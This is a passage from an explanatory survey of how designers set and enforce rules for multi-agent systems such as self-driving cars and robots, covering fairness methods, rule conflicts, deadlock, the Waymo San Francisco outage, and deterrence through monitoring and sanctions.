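LiRA had the highest average welfare in every task. Its largest improvement over equal shares was 29%, in driving, where safety events also fell by about an eighth. But the results varied widely between runs. If we treat the runs as independent, the welfare difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The runs used matched random seeds, so a seed-by-seed comparison might be more conclusive.

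The other tasks are also weak evidence that the method divides a binding limit better. In the harvest, the agents used only about half of the permitted cost. With that much slack, a multiplier normally falls towards zero, so there is nothing left to divide. In the stock task, welfare rose by less than 1%, and every method broke the first limit.

In the buildings task, separate multipliers gave exactly the same result as equal shares. The three multipliers started equal and responded to the same total cost, so they stayed equal.

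Cao and colleagues also examined individual buildings in one matched pair of runs.

| | Share under LiRA | Change in electricity used | Change in comfort reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | 0.395 | −37.6 kWh | +4,430 |
| Building 2 | 0.387 | −32.7 kWh | +480 |
| Building 3 | 0.218 | −18.9 kWh | −30 |

With equal shares, Buildings 1 and 2 were often too cold and Building 3 was often too warm. LiRA gave more responsibility to Buildings 1 and 2, which then cooled less and became more comfortable. Building 1 accounted for about nine tenths of the gain.

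A building that is too cold would benefit from cooling less even without a penalty, so its agent is hardly making a sacrifice for the others. LiRA seems to have corrected a fault left by incomplete training, and longer or better training with equal shares might have done the same.

The result was also sensitive to LiRA's settings. Cao and colleagues tried six variations on the buildings task, such as looking three updates ahead instead of two. Three of the six produced lower average welfare than equal shares, and all six exceeded the grid budget. The main result uses the best of the seven settings, measured on the same three training seeds. A designer should therefore choose LiRA's settings on some training runs and test them on others.

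### Auctioning the right of way

LiRA needs access to every agent's reward, which owners may not want to reveal. Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, use an auction instead. When robots are about to break a safety rule, a barrier filter calculates the total correction $S$ they need to make. The robots then bid for "avoidance credit", which adds up to 1. A robot with credit $c_i$ makes the correction

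$$\Delta_i = \frac{(1-c_i)\,S}{\sum_j (1-c_j)}.$$

The corrections always add up to $S$, whoever wins. If two robots meet and one has 70% of the credit, it makes 30% of the correction and the other makes 70%.

Each robot bids a price and a maximum quantity, so it does not have to reveal all its preferences. The winner pays the value that the others lose because it takes part, according to their bids. If one robot bids 8 for all the credit and the other bids 3, the first gets it and pays 3. A lower bid would not reduce this payment but could lose the auction, so robots have no reason to understate what the credit is worth to them. In equilibrium, the auction divides the credit to maximize its total value to the robots.

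Corbin and colleagues tested this on four real robots that moved at constant speed and could avoid one another only by turning. Robot 1 met each of the others in turn. They compared it with an ordinary barrier filter that made the smallest total change to the robots' steering. The table shows how far each robot had to turn away from its preferred course over the whole test.

| | Ordinary filter (radians) | Auction (radians) |
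|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 5.201 | 3.395 |
| Robot 2 | 1.610 | 1.664 |
| Robot 3 | 1.713 | 2.147 |
| Robot 4 | 2.178 | 3.458 |
| Total | 10.702 | 10.664 |

Both methods enforced the same safety constraint and kept the robots far enough apart, with almost the same total effort. But the ordinary filter made Robot 1 do nearly half of the turning.

Jain's index measures how evenly something is divided. For amounts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

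$$\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i x_i^2},$$

which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and $1/N$ if one agent has everything. For the turning efforts in the table, it rises from 0.77 with the ordinary filter to 0.92 with the auction.

However, the improvement comes from how the researchers programmed the robots' preferences. A robot valued credit eight times as highly after each encounter, so Robot 1 won 50% of the credit in its first encounter, 71% in its second and 92% in its third. A simple counter that gave priority to whichever robot had yielded more often could have had a similar effect without bids or payments. With constant preferences, a robot that always valued the right of way most would have won the most credit every time.

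The method also has two practical gaps. Robots bid before they know how large the total correction will be, and the method doesn't guarantee that a robot can physically make the correction it receives. For example, a slow lorry that loses the auction might be unable to swerve as much as the rule requires.

### Tolls, closures and the value of money

When agents pay for priority, the result depends on how much they care about the payment. Oesterle and colleagues tested this with simulated drivers on a random network of 59 junctions. In one version the authority closed a road, and in another it charged tolls that rose with congestion. Each driver chose the route with the lowest value of

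$$\text{travel time} + v_i \times \text{toll},$$

where $v_i$ is the driver's "value of money", the amount of time that one unit of toll is worth. The researchers drew $v_i$ at random from 0, 1, 2 and 5.

Closures and tolls each reduced average travel time by about 3%. To measure fairness, Oesterle and colleagues fitted a straight line to travel time against the value of money.

| | Extra travel time per unit of $v_i$ |
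|---|---|
| No intervention | −0.01 |
| Road closure | 0.0 |
| Tolls | 0.74 |

With tolls, the drivers who cared most about money ($v_i = 5$) took slower routes to avoid paying, so their trips were about 3.7 time steps longer than those of drivers with $v_i = 0$. Trips averaged around 17 steps. On a family of networks built to show Braess's paradox, closures cut travel time by a few percentage points more than tolls did. As those networks grew, the bias under tolls reversed, and drivers who cared little about money had the longer trips.

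Oesterle and colleagues conclude that restrictions are considerably fairer. The experiment supports this for their measure of fairness, but the comparison favours closures in several ways.

The authority knew in advance which road to close. The researchers had searched for a random network and traffic level where closing one road would help, but they did not select for how tolls would perform. They also knew the best closures for the Braess networks beforehand. Setting the tolls did not require this knowledge because they were based on current congestion.

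The tolls also gave three quarters of the drivers the wrong incentive. They were marginal-cost tolls measured in time, so they were correct only for drivers with $v_i = 1$. Drivers with $v_i = 0$ ignored them, and those with $v_i = 5$ responded as if the tolls were five times the correct amount.

A driver's burden also depends on more than travel time, because the authority can return the toll revenue. Suppose a fast road takes 10 minutes and has a toll of 3, while a slow road takes 14 minutes and is free. Anna counts each unit of toll as 1 minute and Ben counts it as 2. The authority divides the revenue equally between them.

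| | Route | Travel time | Toll, in minutes | Refund, in minutes | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Fast | 10 | 3 | −1.5 | 11.5 |
| Ben | Slow | 14 | 0 | −3 | 11 |

Ben spends four minutes longer on the road but has the smaller burden by his own reckoning. Judged by travel time alone, this arrangement would be unfair to him. Without the refund, he would have the larger burden, 14 against 13. Oesterle and colleagues found that tolls looked much less effective once they counted the payments as a cost, but a refund would return that money to drivers.

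The problem may not arise for artificial agents. A company that trains a whole fleet can give every car the same $v_i$, so travel time cannot depend on it. This does not work for cars from other manufacturers or for human drivers.

Closures can be unfair in ways that a slope against the value of money does not measure. In the double network described earlier, closing the link shortened one group's trips but lengthened the other's, although every driver faced the same closure. A closure also applies equally to a driver rushing to hospital and one sightseeing, whereas a toll lets people with urgent trips pay for the faster road if they can afford it.

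### Requiring teammates to behave alike

A designer can also make fairness itself a rule, encoded as either a constraint or a penalty. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, tried both on three simulated pursuers chasing an evader. All three received the same reward whichever of them caught the evader. Often two pursuers learned to herd the evader towards the third, which then made most of the captures.

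Grupen and colleagues call a team fair if the distribution of rewards does not depend on a sensitive attribute, in this case each agent's identity. They credit each capture to the pursuer that made it and measure the dependence with mutual information,

$$I(R;Z) = H(R) - H(R \mid Z),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $Z$ is the attribute and $H$ measures uncertainty. Suppose somebody picks one of the three pursuers at random and asks whether it made the capture. If the same pursuer always does, its identity settles the answer and $I$ is about 0.92 bits. If each makes a third of the captures at random, identity reveals nothing and $I$ is 0.

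The constraint, called Fair-E, gives all pursuers the same policy network. Grupen and colleagues prove that this makes $I(R;Z)$ zero if the agents have the same abilities and no agent tends to start in a better position than another. The penalty version, Fair-ER, lets each agent have its own network but penalizes it for heading in a different direction from its teammates. The penalty is proportional to 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their headings, so it is zero when the headings match and largest when they are opposite.

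Both methods made captures more even, but their effect on the success rate depended on the pursuers' speed. Fair-E's success rate dropped sharply when the pursuers' speed fell below 0.9, compared with the evader's speed of 1, because slower pursuers need different roles. Unconstrained pursuers kept succeeding down to a speed of 0.5. With penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.5, Fair-ER kept its success rate down to a speed of 0.7 by giving up a little fairness. With a weight of 1, it did worse than Fair-E's constraint.

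A fairness score can also improve because the agents perform worse. Grupen and colleagues point out that when slow pursuers fail to catch the evader, none of them gets a reward, so $I(R;Z)$ is close to zero. A designer should therefore always report fairness together with how well the agents did their job.

Requiring the pursuers to behave alike is also stricter than requiring that they have equal chances. They could draw lots before each chase to decide which of them makes the capture. A pursuer's identity would then not predict its reward, and the team could keep its division of labour. The draw needs only a shared random number, like the one that helped the two vans coordinate.

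### Penalizing unequal rewards

In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalize differences in reward directly. Their method, Fair-PPO, can use any of three fairness measures. In each, some agents have a sensitive attribute, such as impaired mobility, that should not affect their expected reward.

| Measure | What should be equal |
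|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average rewards of agents with and without the attribute |
| Counterfactual fairness | Each agent's reward before and after everyone's attribute is reversed |
| Conditional statistical parity | The two groups' average rewards among agents who are alike in a relevant way, such as medical priority |

For demographic parity, the penalty is

$$\alpha\,\big|\bar G_1 - \bar G_0\big| + \beta\,\big|\bar V_1 - \bar V_0\big|.$$

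Here $\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$ are the two groups' average rewards in the last trial, and $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$ are the average rewards that the agents' networks predict for each group. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much past and expected differences matter.

One test simulated a hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Three learning agents assigned patients to wards, sent escorts to patients who needed help moving, and moved doctors between wards. The aim was to treat patients with and without impaired mobility equally well. The table includes two earlier fairness methods, FEN and SOTO.

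| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 105.92 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha$ = 0.25, $\beta$ = 0.25 | 105.74 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha$ = 0.25, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 |

The fairest setting reduced the gap by 22%, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. The penalty does not always narrow the gap, which was slightly larger with both weights at 0.25 than with no penalty. SOTO treated more than three times as many patients as the fairest version of Fair-PPO.

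How much the fairness penalty reduces throughput is also uncertain. In a second comparison on the same simulated hospital, La Malfa and colleagues report 63.85 patients a day without the penalty, compared with 105.92 in the first. The drop from 105.92 to 68.69 may therefore reflect differences between training runs more than the penalty.

Another test showed that fairness between groups does not guarantee equality between individuals. Agents gathered berries, and half of them could move only every second turn. FEN had the smallest gap between fast and slow agents but the worst score on the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents receive the same reward and rises with inequality. It also had the lowest average reward, because its agents ate so many berries that they exhausted the supply.

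### Taking turns at an intersection

Fairness and safety can conflict if both are penalties in the same objective, because an agent may accept a little more danger for a fairer result. *Fair and Safe* (Shi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates them in a controller for self-driving cars at an intersection. At each moment, a central program gives one car the right to follow its planned path. A barrier filter in the car then adjusts its steering and acceleration to avoid collisions.

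To choose the car, the program calculates a priority score $p_i$ for each one, based mainly on how long it has waited and when it last had a turn. It then subtracts a penalty for inequality:

$$p_i - \frac{1.5}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(p_j - p_i, 0) - \frac{0.5}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(p_i - p_j, 0).$$

The first sum covers cars with higher scores than car $i$, and the second covers cars with lower ones. The program also adds a bonus for cars whose speed differs from the average, and the car with the highest result gets the turn. If a car has had half or more of the last 50 turns, it has to wait unless every other car has too.

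Shi and colleagues compared this controller with an all-way stop and with traffic lights on a fixed schedule. The table gives results for heavy traffic that came mostly from two of the four directions. The fairness score is Jain's index for the number of turns each car had.

| | All-way stop | Fair controller | Fixed traffic lights | Fair controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
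| Cars per hour | 1,440 | 3,480 | 2,400 | 3,480 |
| Average delay | 5.06 s | 3.92 s | 7.12 s | 4.06 s |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close approaches | 0 | 35 | 28 | 42 |
| Smallest gap | 3.54 m | 0.14 m | 1.02 m | 0.27 m |

The controller was fairer and let more cars through with shorter delays. But Shi and colleagues' conclusion that it does not sacrifice safety is too strong. Two cars came within 14 centimetres of each other, although the researchers had set the minimum safe distance to 2 metres. The simulated cars could also accelerate and brake at up to 15 m/s², harder than ordinary tyres allow, so real cars might have collided.

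One likely reason is that the safety filter is not a strict constraint. It contains a slack variable $\beta$ that relaxes the safety condition so that the car always has a permitted action. The filter minimizes

$$\|u_2\|^2 + 100\,(\beta - 1)^2,$$

where $u_2$ is the change it makes to the car's controls. A slack of 1 therefore costs nothing, and more slack is available at a price. This makes the safety rule partly a penalty. A stricter version would penalize any slack above zero and make the car brake whenever it needed some.

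The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the fairness rule, because neither the all-way stop nor the traffic lights used the rest of the controller. A direct test would run the same controller with and without the inequality terms. It should also compare delays for each direction, because Jain's index here is based on turns, and two cars with the same number of turns may still wait for different lengths of time.

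## Handling rules that conflict or bring everything to a halt

Suppose one rule requires a car to stay at least 40 metres from the car ahead, and another requires it to stay at least 40 metres from the car behind. Wherever the car drives between those two cars, its gaps to them add up to 70 metres, but the rules require at least 80. No action satisfies both rules, so together they are infeasible.

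When no action is permitted, the car's next move can depend on how the constraint is coded. The masking formula given earlier would divide by zero. Huang and Ontañón's version gives all forbidden actions the same very low score, so the car would pick one at random. A barrier filter's quadratic program would have no solution.

Designers can avoid some conflicts when they write the rules. Under RSS, only the rear car is responsible for the gap between two cars, so a car with traffic ahead and behind is responsible only for the gap ahead. Other conflicts arise from conditions on the road, as when a parked lorry blocks a lane and a car can pass only by crossing a solid line.

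### Breaking a rule at a price

A slack variable is an amount by which the car may fall short of a rule, at a price. Let $d_f$ and $d_r$ be the gaps in front and behind, $s_f$ and $s_r$ the two shortfalls, and $w_f$ and $w_r$ their weights. The program then solves

$$\min\ w_f s_f^2 + w_r s_r^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_f \ge 40 - s_f, \quad d_r \ge 40 - s_r, \quad s_f, s_r \ge 0.$$

In the 70-metre space the shortfalls must add up to 10, and the split with the lowest total penalty is $s_f = 10\,w_r/(w_f + w_r)$. The table also shows what happens if the program does not square the shortfalls.

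| Weights (front, rear) | Gaps with squared shortfalls | Gaps with plain shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 35 m ahead, 35 m behind | Any split with 30 to 40 m on each side |
| 4, 1 | 38 m ahead, 32 m behind | 40 m ahead, 30 m behind |

The program can now always find an action, but the constraint has become a penalty, so the designer again has to choose weights. Squaring spreads the shortfall over both gaps, but the car may then break a rule slightly even when it could obey. The same effect left the heating controllers 0.1 kilowatts over their limit.

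Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, accept this drawback. Their planner sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency), with penalty weights that differ by orders of magnitude between tiers. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints, so the planner can violate even collision avoidance at a penalty. Penalising shortfalls directly, with large enough weights, would give exact compliance whenever it is possible, but the researchers square the shortfalls because they found that this made their solver much more reliable.

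In tests on 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of that of the recorded human drivers. However, its compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface.

Giving the more important rule a much larger weight does not guarantee that the planner will follow it. Suppose safety has a weight of 1,000 and comfort a weight of 1, and each violation is squared, multiplied by its weight and summed over time steps. Breaking a safety rule by one unit for one step then costs 1,000, the same as breaking a comfort rule by 10 units for ten steps. If avoiding the safety violation added more than 1,000 in comfort penalties, the planner would break the safety rule.

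To save computation, all the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each step, so loosening one rule loosens them all. For example, the speed limit and the rule about staying near the planned route are in the same tier. If the car has to be 2 metres further off its route than allowed, the shared slack rises to 2. As the constraints are written, the car can then also exceed the speed limit by 2 m/s without further penalty. The planner records how far the car broke each rule, so an engineer can find such cases afterwards.

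### Ranking the rules

With a strict ranking, the car breaks the least important rule first, however large or small the violations. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a method of this kind at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They don't treat any situation as infeasible, because a car sometimes has only bad options and must still choose the least bad.

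In a rulebook, each rule is a function $r$ that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 meaning full compliance. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. When every rule has its own rank, we compare outcomes on the top rule and move to the next rule only if they tie.

A program can compute this in stages. In the 70-metre space, if the front gap ranks higher, the program first minimizes the front shortfall, which gives 0. It then holds the front gap at 40 metres as a constraint and minimizes the rear shortfall, which leaves a rear gap of 30 metres. Hajieghrary and colleagues decided against this approach because solving several problems at every step takes longer.

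A strict ranking can also favour the top rule too much. If the space shrinks to 45 metres, the car still keeps 40 metres ahead and leaves only 5 behind. Minimising the sum of squared shortfalls, with weights of 4 and 1, would give 33 ahead and 12 behind. The designer can fix the ranking by adding a rule at the top that requires at least 15 metres on both sides, which gives 30 ahead and 15 behind.

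The ranking doesn't have to cover every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | Yes | No |
| *b*: squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | No |
| *c*: pass over the line | No | No | Yes |
| *d*: pass over the line, by a longer route | No | No | Yes |

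The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and keeping the path short lowest. If it does not order clearance and lane keeping relative to each other, it eliminates *a* and *d* but leaves open whether the car should take *b* or *c*. The car should take *c* if clearance ranks higher and *b* if lane keeping does. The designer can also give rules equal rank and combine them with weights. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes an ordinary weighted sum as the special case in which all rules have equal rank.

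The order of the rules can matter a great deal in an emergency. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, two simulated vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 metres to stop even if the other vehicles had stood still. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. That vehicle was driving on the wrong side, so the car was not at fault. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers, should set such priorities after a public debate.

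By one estimate, covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen groups. A single ranking of the rules may also not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road.

A strict ranking of rules is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. If avoiding collisions always comes first, any reduction in the risk of a crash outweighs any delay, and a car that compared risks exactly would stay parked. A 2026 extension, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, therefore addresses uncertain outcomes.

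### Keeping a fallback action available

Some conflicts arise only because the planner does not look far enough ahead. In an example from *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car is overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the car needs ten more seconds to finish but will reach the sign in eight, a planner that looks three seconds ahead will not detect the conflict for the first five seconds. By then, the car may be unable to finish or drop back in time, so it would have to break the rule.

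A designer can prevent this with the safeguard described earlier, accepting only plans that end with room to brake to a stop. That stop is a fallback, which the rules permit and the car can carry out whatever happens next. If the next search finds no permitted plan, the car carries out the stop from its previous plan.

The guarantee covers only the situations the designer allowed for. If another car cuts into the space needed for stopping, the fallback may no longer be safe. A program that handles one threat at a time, such as Choi and colleagues' drone filter, can also run out of safe actions when it faces several at once.

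Stopping can also cause problems. A stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, and one in the middle of a junction blocks other traffic. If every car's fallback is to stop and wait, they may all end up waiting for one another.

### Deadlock at a four-way stop

In a deadlock, every agent obeys the rule and none can proceed. Suppose four cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment, and each must yield to any car that arrived earlier or at the same time. Every car then waits for the other three, and no rule about collisions will get them moving.

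Yielding to the car on the right settles the order when there are three cars. If no car comes from the east, the car from the south has nobody on its right and goes first, followed by the car from the west and then the car from the north. With four cars, each has another on its right, so they all wait for each other and none can go.

A tie-breaking rule has to produce an order without cycles. For example, each car could have a unique number, and the car with the lowest number would go first. To stop the same car from always winning, the rule can compare waiting times first, as "Rules of the Road" does.

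A penalty for waiting would not be enough. Four identical cars would reach the point where waiting costs too much at the same moment, and they would all set off together. Cars that cannot communicate can use chance instead. If each sets off with probability ¼ in each round, the probability that exactly one does so is

$$4 \times \tfrac14 \times \left(\tfrac34\right)^3 \approx 0.42.$$

On average, it takes 2.4 rounds until one car starts alone. In about a quarter of rounds, two or more cars start at once and have to stop again, which a shared order would avoid.

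### Why cautious robots freeze in crowds

A single robot can come to a halt among people who are all able to move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause studied this "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot*, and later researchers identified two causes.

One reason a rule can halt a robot is that uncertainty grows with time. Suppose a robot must avoid every place where a pedestrian might be, and the pedestrian walks at up to 1.8 m/s. After three seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 5.4 metres. One person in the middle of a passage 10 metres wide would then block the robot's path. In a dense crowd, the robot finds no permitted route.

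*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where every person will walk, as long as it does not expect them to cooperate. Suppose people are walking towards a robot with gaps of 60 centimetres between them, and the robot needs 80. If it treats their paths as fixed, it finds no way through, although people would move aside a little as it approached. The robot's model therefore has to include how people respond to its actions.

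This makes the robot's safety depend on people's cooperation, so the robot still needs a fallback in case they do not move. A more cautious approach is to avoid getting stuck. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) had a robot predict where pedestrians would leave it no room and steer around that area early. They report that the robot froze over 80% less often in difficult tests, but a detour only helps if there is space around the crowd.

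### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and this rule mostly worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The trouble came from an additional check. A car that was unsure could ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and it waited until it got an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars.

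In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) wrote that requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m. and that answers took longer than normal. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The filing does not give the number of requests, but a queue can build up quickly. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25, for example, 275 cars will be waiting after 55 minutes, and the newest request will take almost 14 minutes to reach the front.

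Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback when one car's software is uncertain. During the power cut, hundreds of cars running the same software were uncertain about the same thing at once. A test with one car, or with a few unrelated problems, would not have revealed this.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, so not all of them were at dark signals. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

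Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

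Some robotaxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent. The tie-breaking rules for a four-way stop also require somebody to determine an order for the whole group.

Waymo's two main changes were to alert its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase and to let them mark a region as having a power cut. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

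These changes address power cuts, but other events can also stop a fleet. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were again part of a gridlock when more than 100,000 people came to the city for the holiday. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards, including proof that driverless fleets can cope with large incidents.

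### Writing exceptions into the rule

Sometimes a driver ought to break a rule. A car may need to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry or make way for an ambulance. A rigid constraint would keep it behind the lorry indefinitely, but under a penalty, it could cross the line and accept the deduction. This is the earlier objection to regimentation, and it applies only to constraints that leave out the exception.

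In a social law that forbids action $a$ under condition $\varphi$, the designer can add an exception $e$ to the condition:

$$(a,\ \varphi \text{ and not } e).$$

For the solid line, $e$ might be "a stationary obstacle blocks the lane, and the opposite lane is clear long enough to pass". The program can still check the new rule before every action. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that adds layers of exceptions to basic traffic rules in this way, so a monitor can tell justified violations from unjustified ones. The survey also compares such exceptions with the legal doctrine of necessity, under which a person may break a rule to prevent greater harm.

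A ranking produces many exceptions automatically. If avoiding collisions ranks above lane keeping, nobody has to list all the obstacles that justify crossing the line. But a ranking can also create exceptions that the designer never intended. Waymo corrected one in autumn 2025, after its cars failed to stay stopped for school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a recall notice filed with the US road-safety regulator, the update stopped the software from ranking moving out of other vehicles' way above waiting for a bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, for a July 2026 recall, describes a similar fault. The software could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which was one of the reasons why cars might drive at speed into motorway construction zones.

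Written exceptions have a different weakness, because the car has to recognize when they apply. Suppose a car really needs to cross a solid line on one trip in 10,000, and its detector always notices. If the detector also mistakenly reports a blocked lane on one trip in 1,000, about ten out of eleven crossings will be unjustified. Rare exceptions therefore need very accurate tests. The designer can limit the damage by having the exception suspend only the rule about the line, so that the collision rule still applies. A car that crosses by mistake then commits a traffic offence, but it still checks that the opposite lane is clear.

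Some exceptions depend on another person's authority. A police officer can wave a car through a red light or hold it at a green one. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because they did not always stay stopped when police directed them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A rule that says only "obey the officer" would leave some cases unresolved. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, or if that person is not an officer.

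## Securing compliance from agents the designer does not control

A designer needs access to an agent to add penalties to its objective or constrain its actions. Waymo, for example, can change how its own cars behave with a software update, but it has no such control over a rival's cars or human drivers. Without access to an agent, a designer can still shape the shared environment, set conditions for entering it, and punish violations.

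An action constraint can be built into the environment instead of the agent. A barrier between two lanes stops every car from changing lanes, whoever wrote its software, and a server can refuse a request from any program. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, describe systems that prevent forbidden actions by controlling access to resources and communication channels, but note that covering every action this way is often difficult or impossible. For example, a barrier cannot stop a car from accelerating into a gap.

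Conditions of entry can include certified software, a verified identity and a deposit. The deposit matters because a sanction works only if somebody can collect it. Many operators have no stronger sanction than exclusion, and an excluded agent loses only what it would have earned by staying. If access to a toll road is worth 10 to a company, the threat of exclusion cannot deter a violation worth 12 to it, even if the operator detects every violation.

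*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes enforcement by a central authority, by other agents and by the agents themselves. Enforcers may also need an incentive to act. In one of the paper's examples, an agent called Bob has two seconds to fine another agent, Alice, and faces removal from the system if he fails.

### The deterrence condition

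Let $g$ be what an agent gains from a violation, $p$ the probability that a monitor detects it, and $S$ the sanction that follows. On average the violation earns the agent $g - pS$, so it does not pay if

$$pS > g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad S > \frac{g}{p}.$$

At the merge, the most eager car gains 8 by closing the gap. If the road authority detects every closure, any fine above 8 deters that car. If it detects only half of them, the fine must exceed 16. At that detection rate, an authority that only wants to charge for the harm of 5 must charge 10 per detected closure, so that the average charge across all closures is 5.

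The gain and the detection probability must cover the same period. Suppose a company gains 8 every day from a violation, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it once over five days. The company gains 40 in that time, so the sanction must exceed 40 / 0.5 = 80. Using the daily gain instead would give 16, which is too low.

Deterrence also depends on how likely agents think they are to be caught. If a driver gains 8 by closing the gap and believes that cameras catch one violation in twenty, only a fine above 160 will deter them, even if the cameras actually catch half.

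### Inferring violations that no camera recorded

Better monitoring allows smaller sanctions. Criado and Such simulated robots that move between offices through corridors, some of which have cameras. A rule forbids them from entering an office that another robot occupies. An ordinary monitor counts only violations its cameras record.

The improved monitor also infers actions it did not observe. If a robot starts in office E and a camera then records it leaving office A, it must have moved from E to A in between. If every move open to a robot was forbidden, the monitor can detect the violation without identifying which move the robot made. The last two columns of the table show a gain of 8 divided by the detection rates that Criado and Such report.

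| Corridors with cameras | Detected by cameras alone | Detected with inference | Sanction needed, cameras alone | Sanction needed, with inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% | 72.7 | 34.8 |
| 40% | 31% | 52% | 25.8 | 15.4 |
| 60% | 55% | 81% | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| 80% | 78% | 95% | 10.3 | 8.4 |

The simulated robots moved at random. A robot that knew where the cameras were could favor corridors without them, so its chance of detection would be lower than these averages.

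The monitor reports a violation only when nothing else could explain the evidence. This prevents false reports as long as the map and the recordings are correct, but a correct report can still be unfair. The robots cannot stand still, so a robot with only occupied offices around it has to break the rule. Criado and Such point out that their method detects violations without deciding who is responsible, and that unavoidable violations can reveal a badly designed rule.

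### Who pays for false accusations

Most monitors sometimes accuse an agent that has obeyed. If this happens with probability $q$, obeying costs an agent $qS$ on average. The sanction then has to satisfy

$$S > \frac{g}{p-q}.$$

With $p$ = 0.5 and $q$ = 0.1, the fine needed to deter the fourth car rises from 16 to 20. Each car that leaves the gap open then loses an average of 2 per merge, which is more than the first car could have gained by closing it. If the fine deters every car, obedient cars pay all the fines. If $q$ equals $p$, no fine works, because a car is equally likely to be fined whether it obeys or not.

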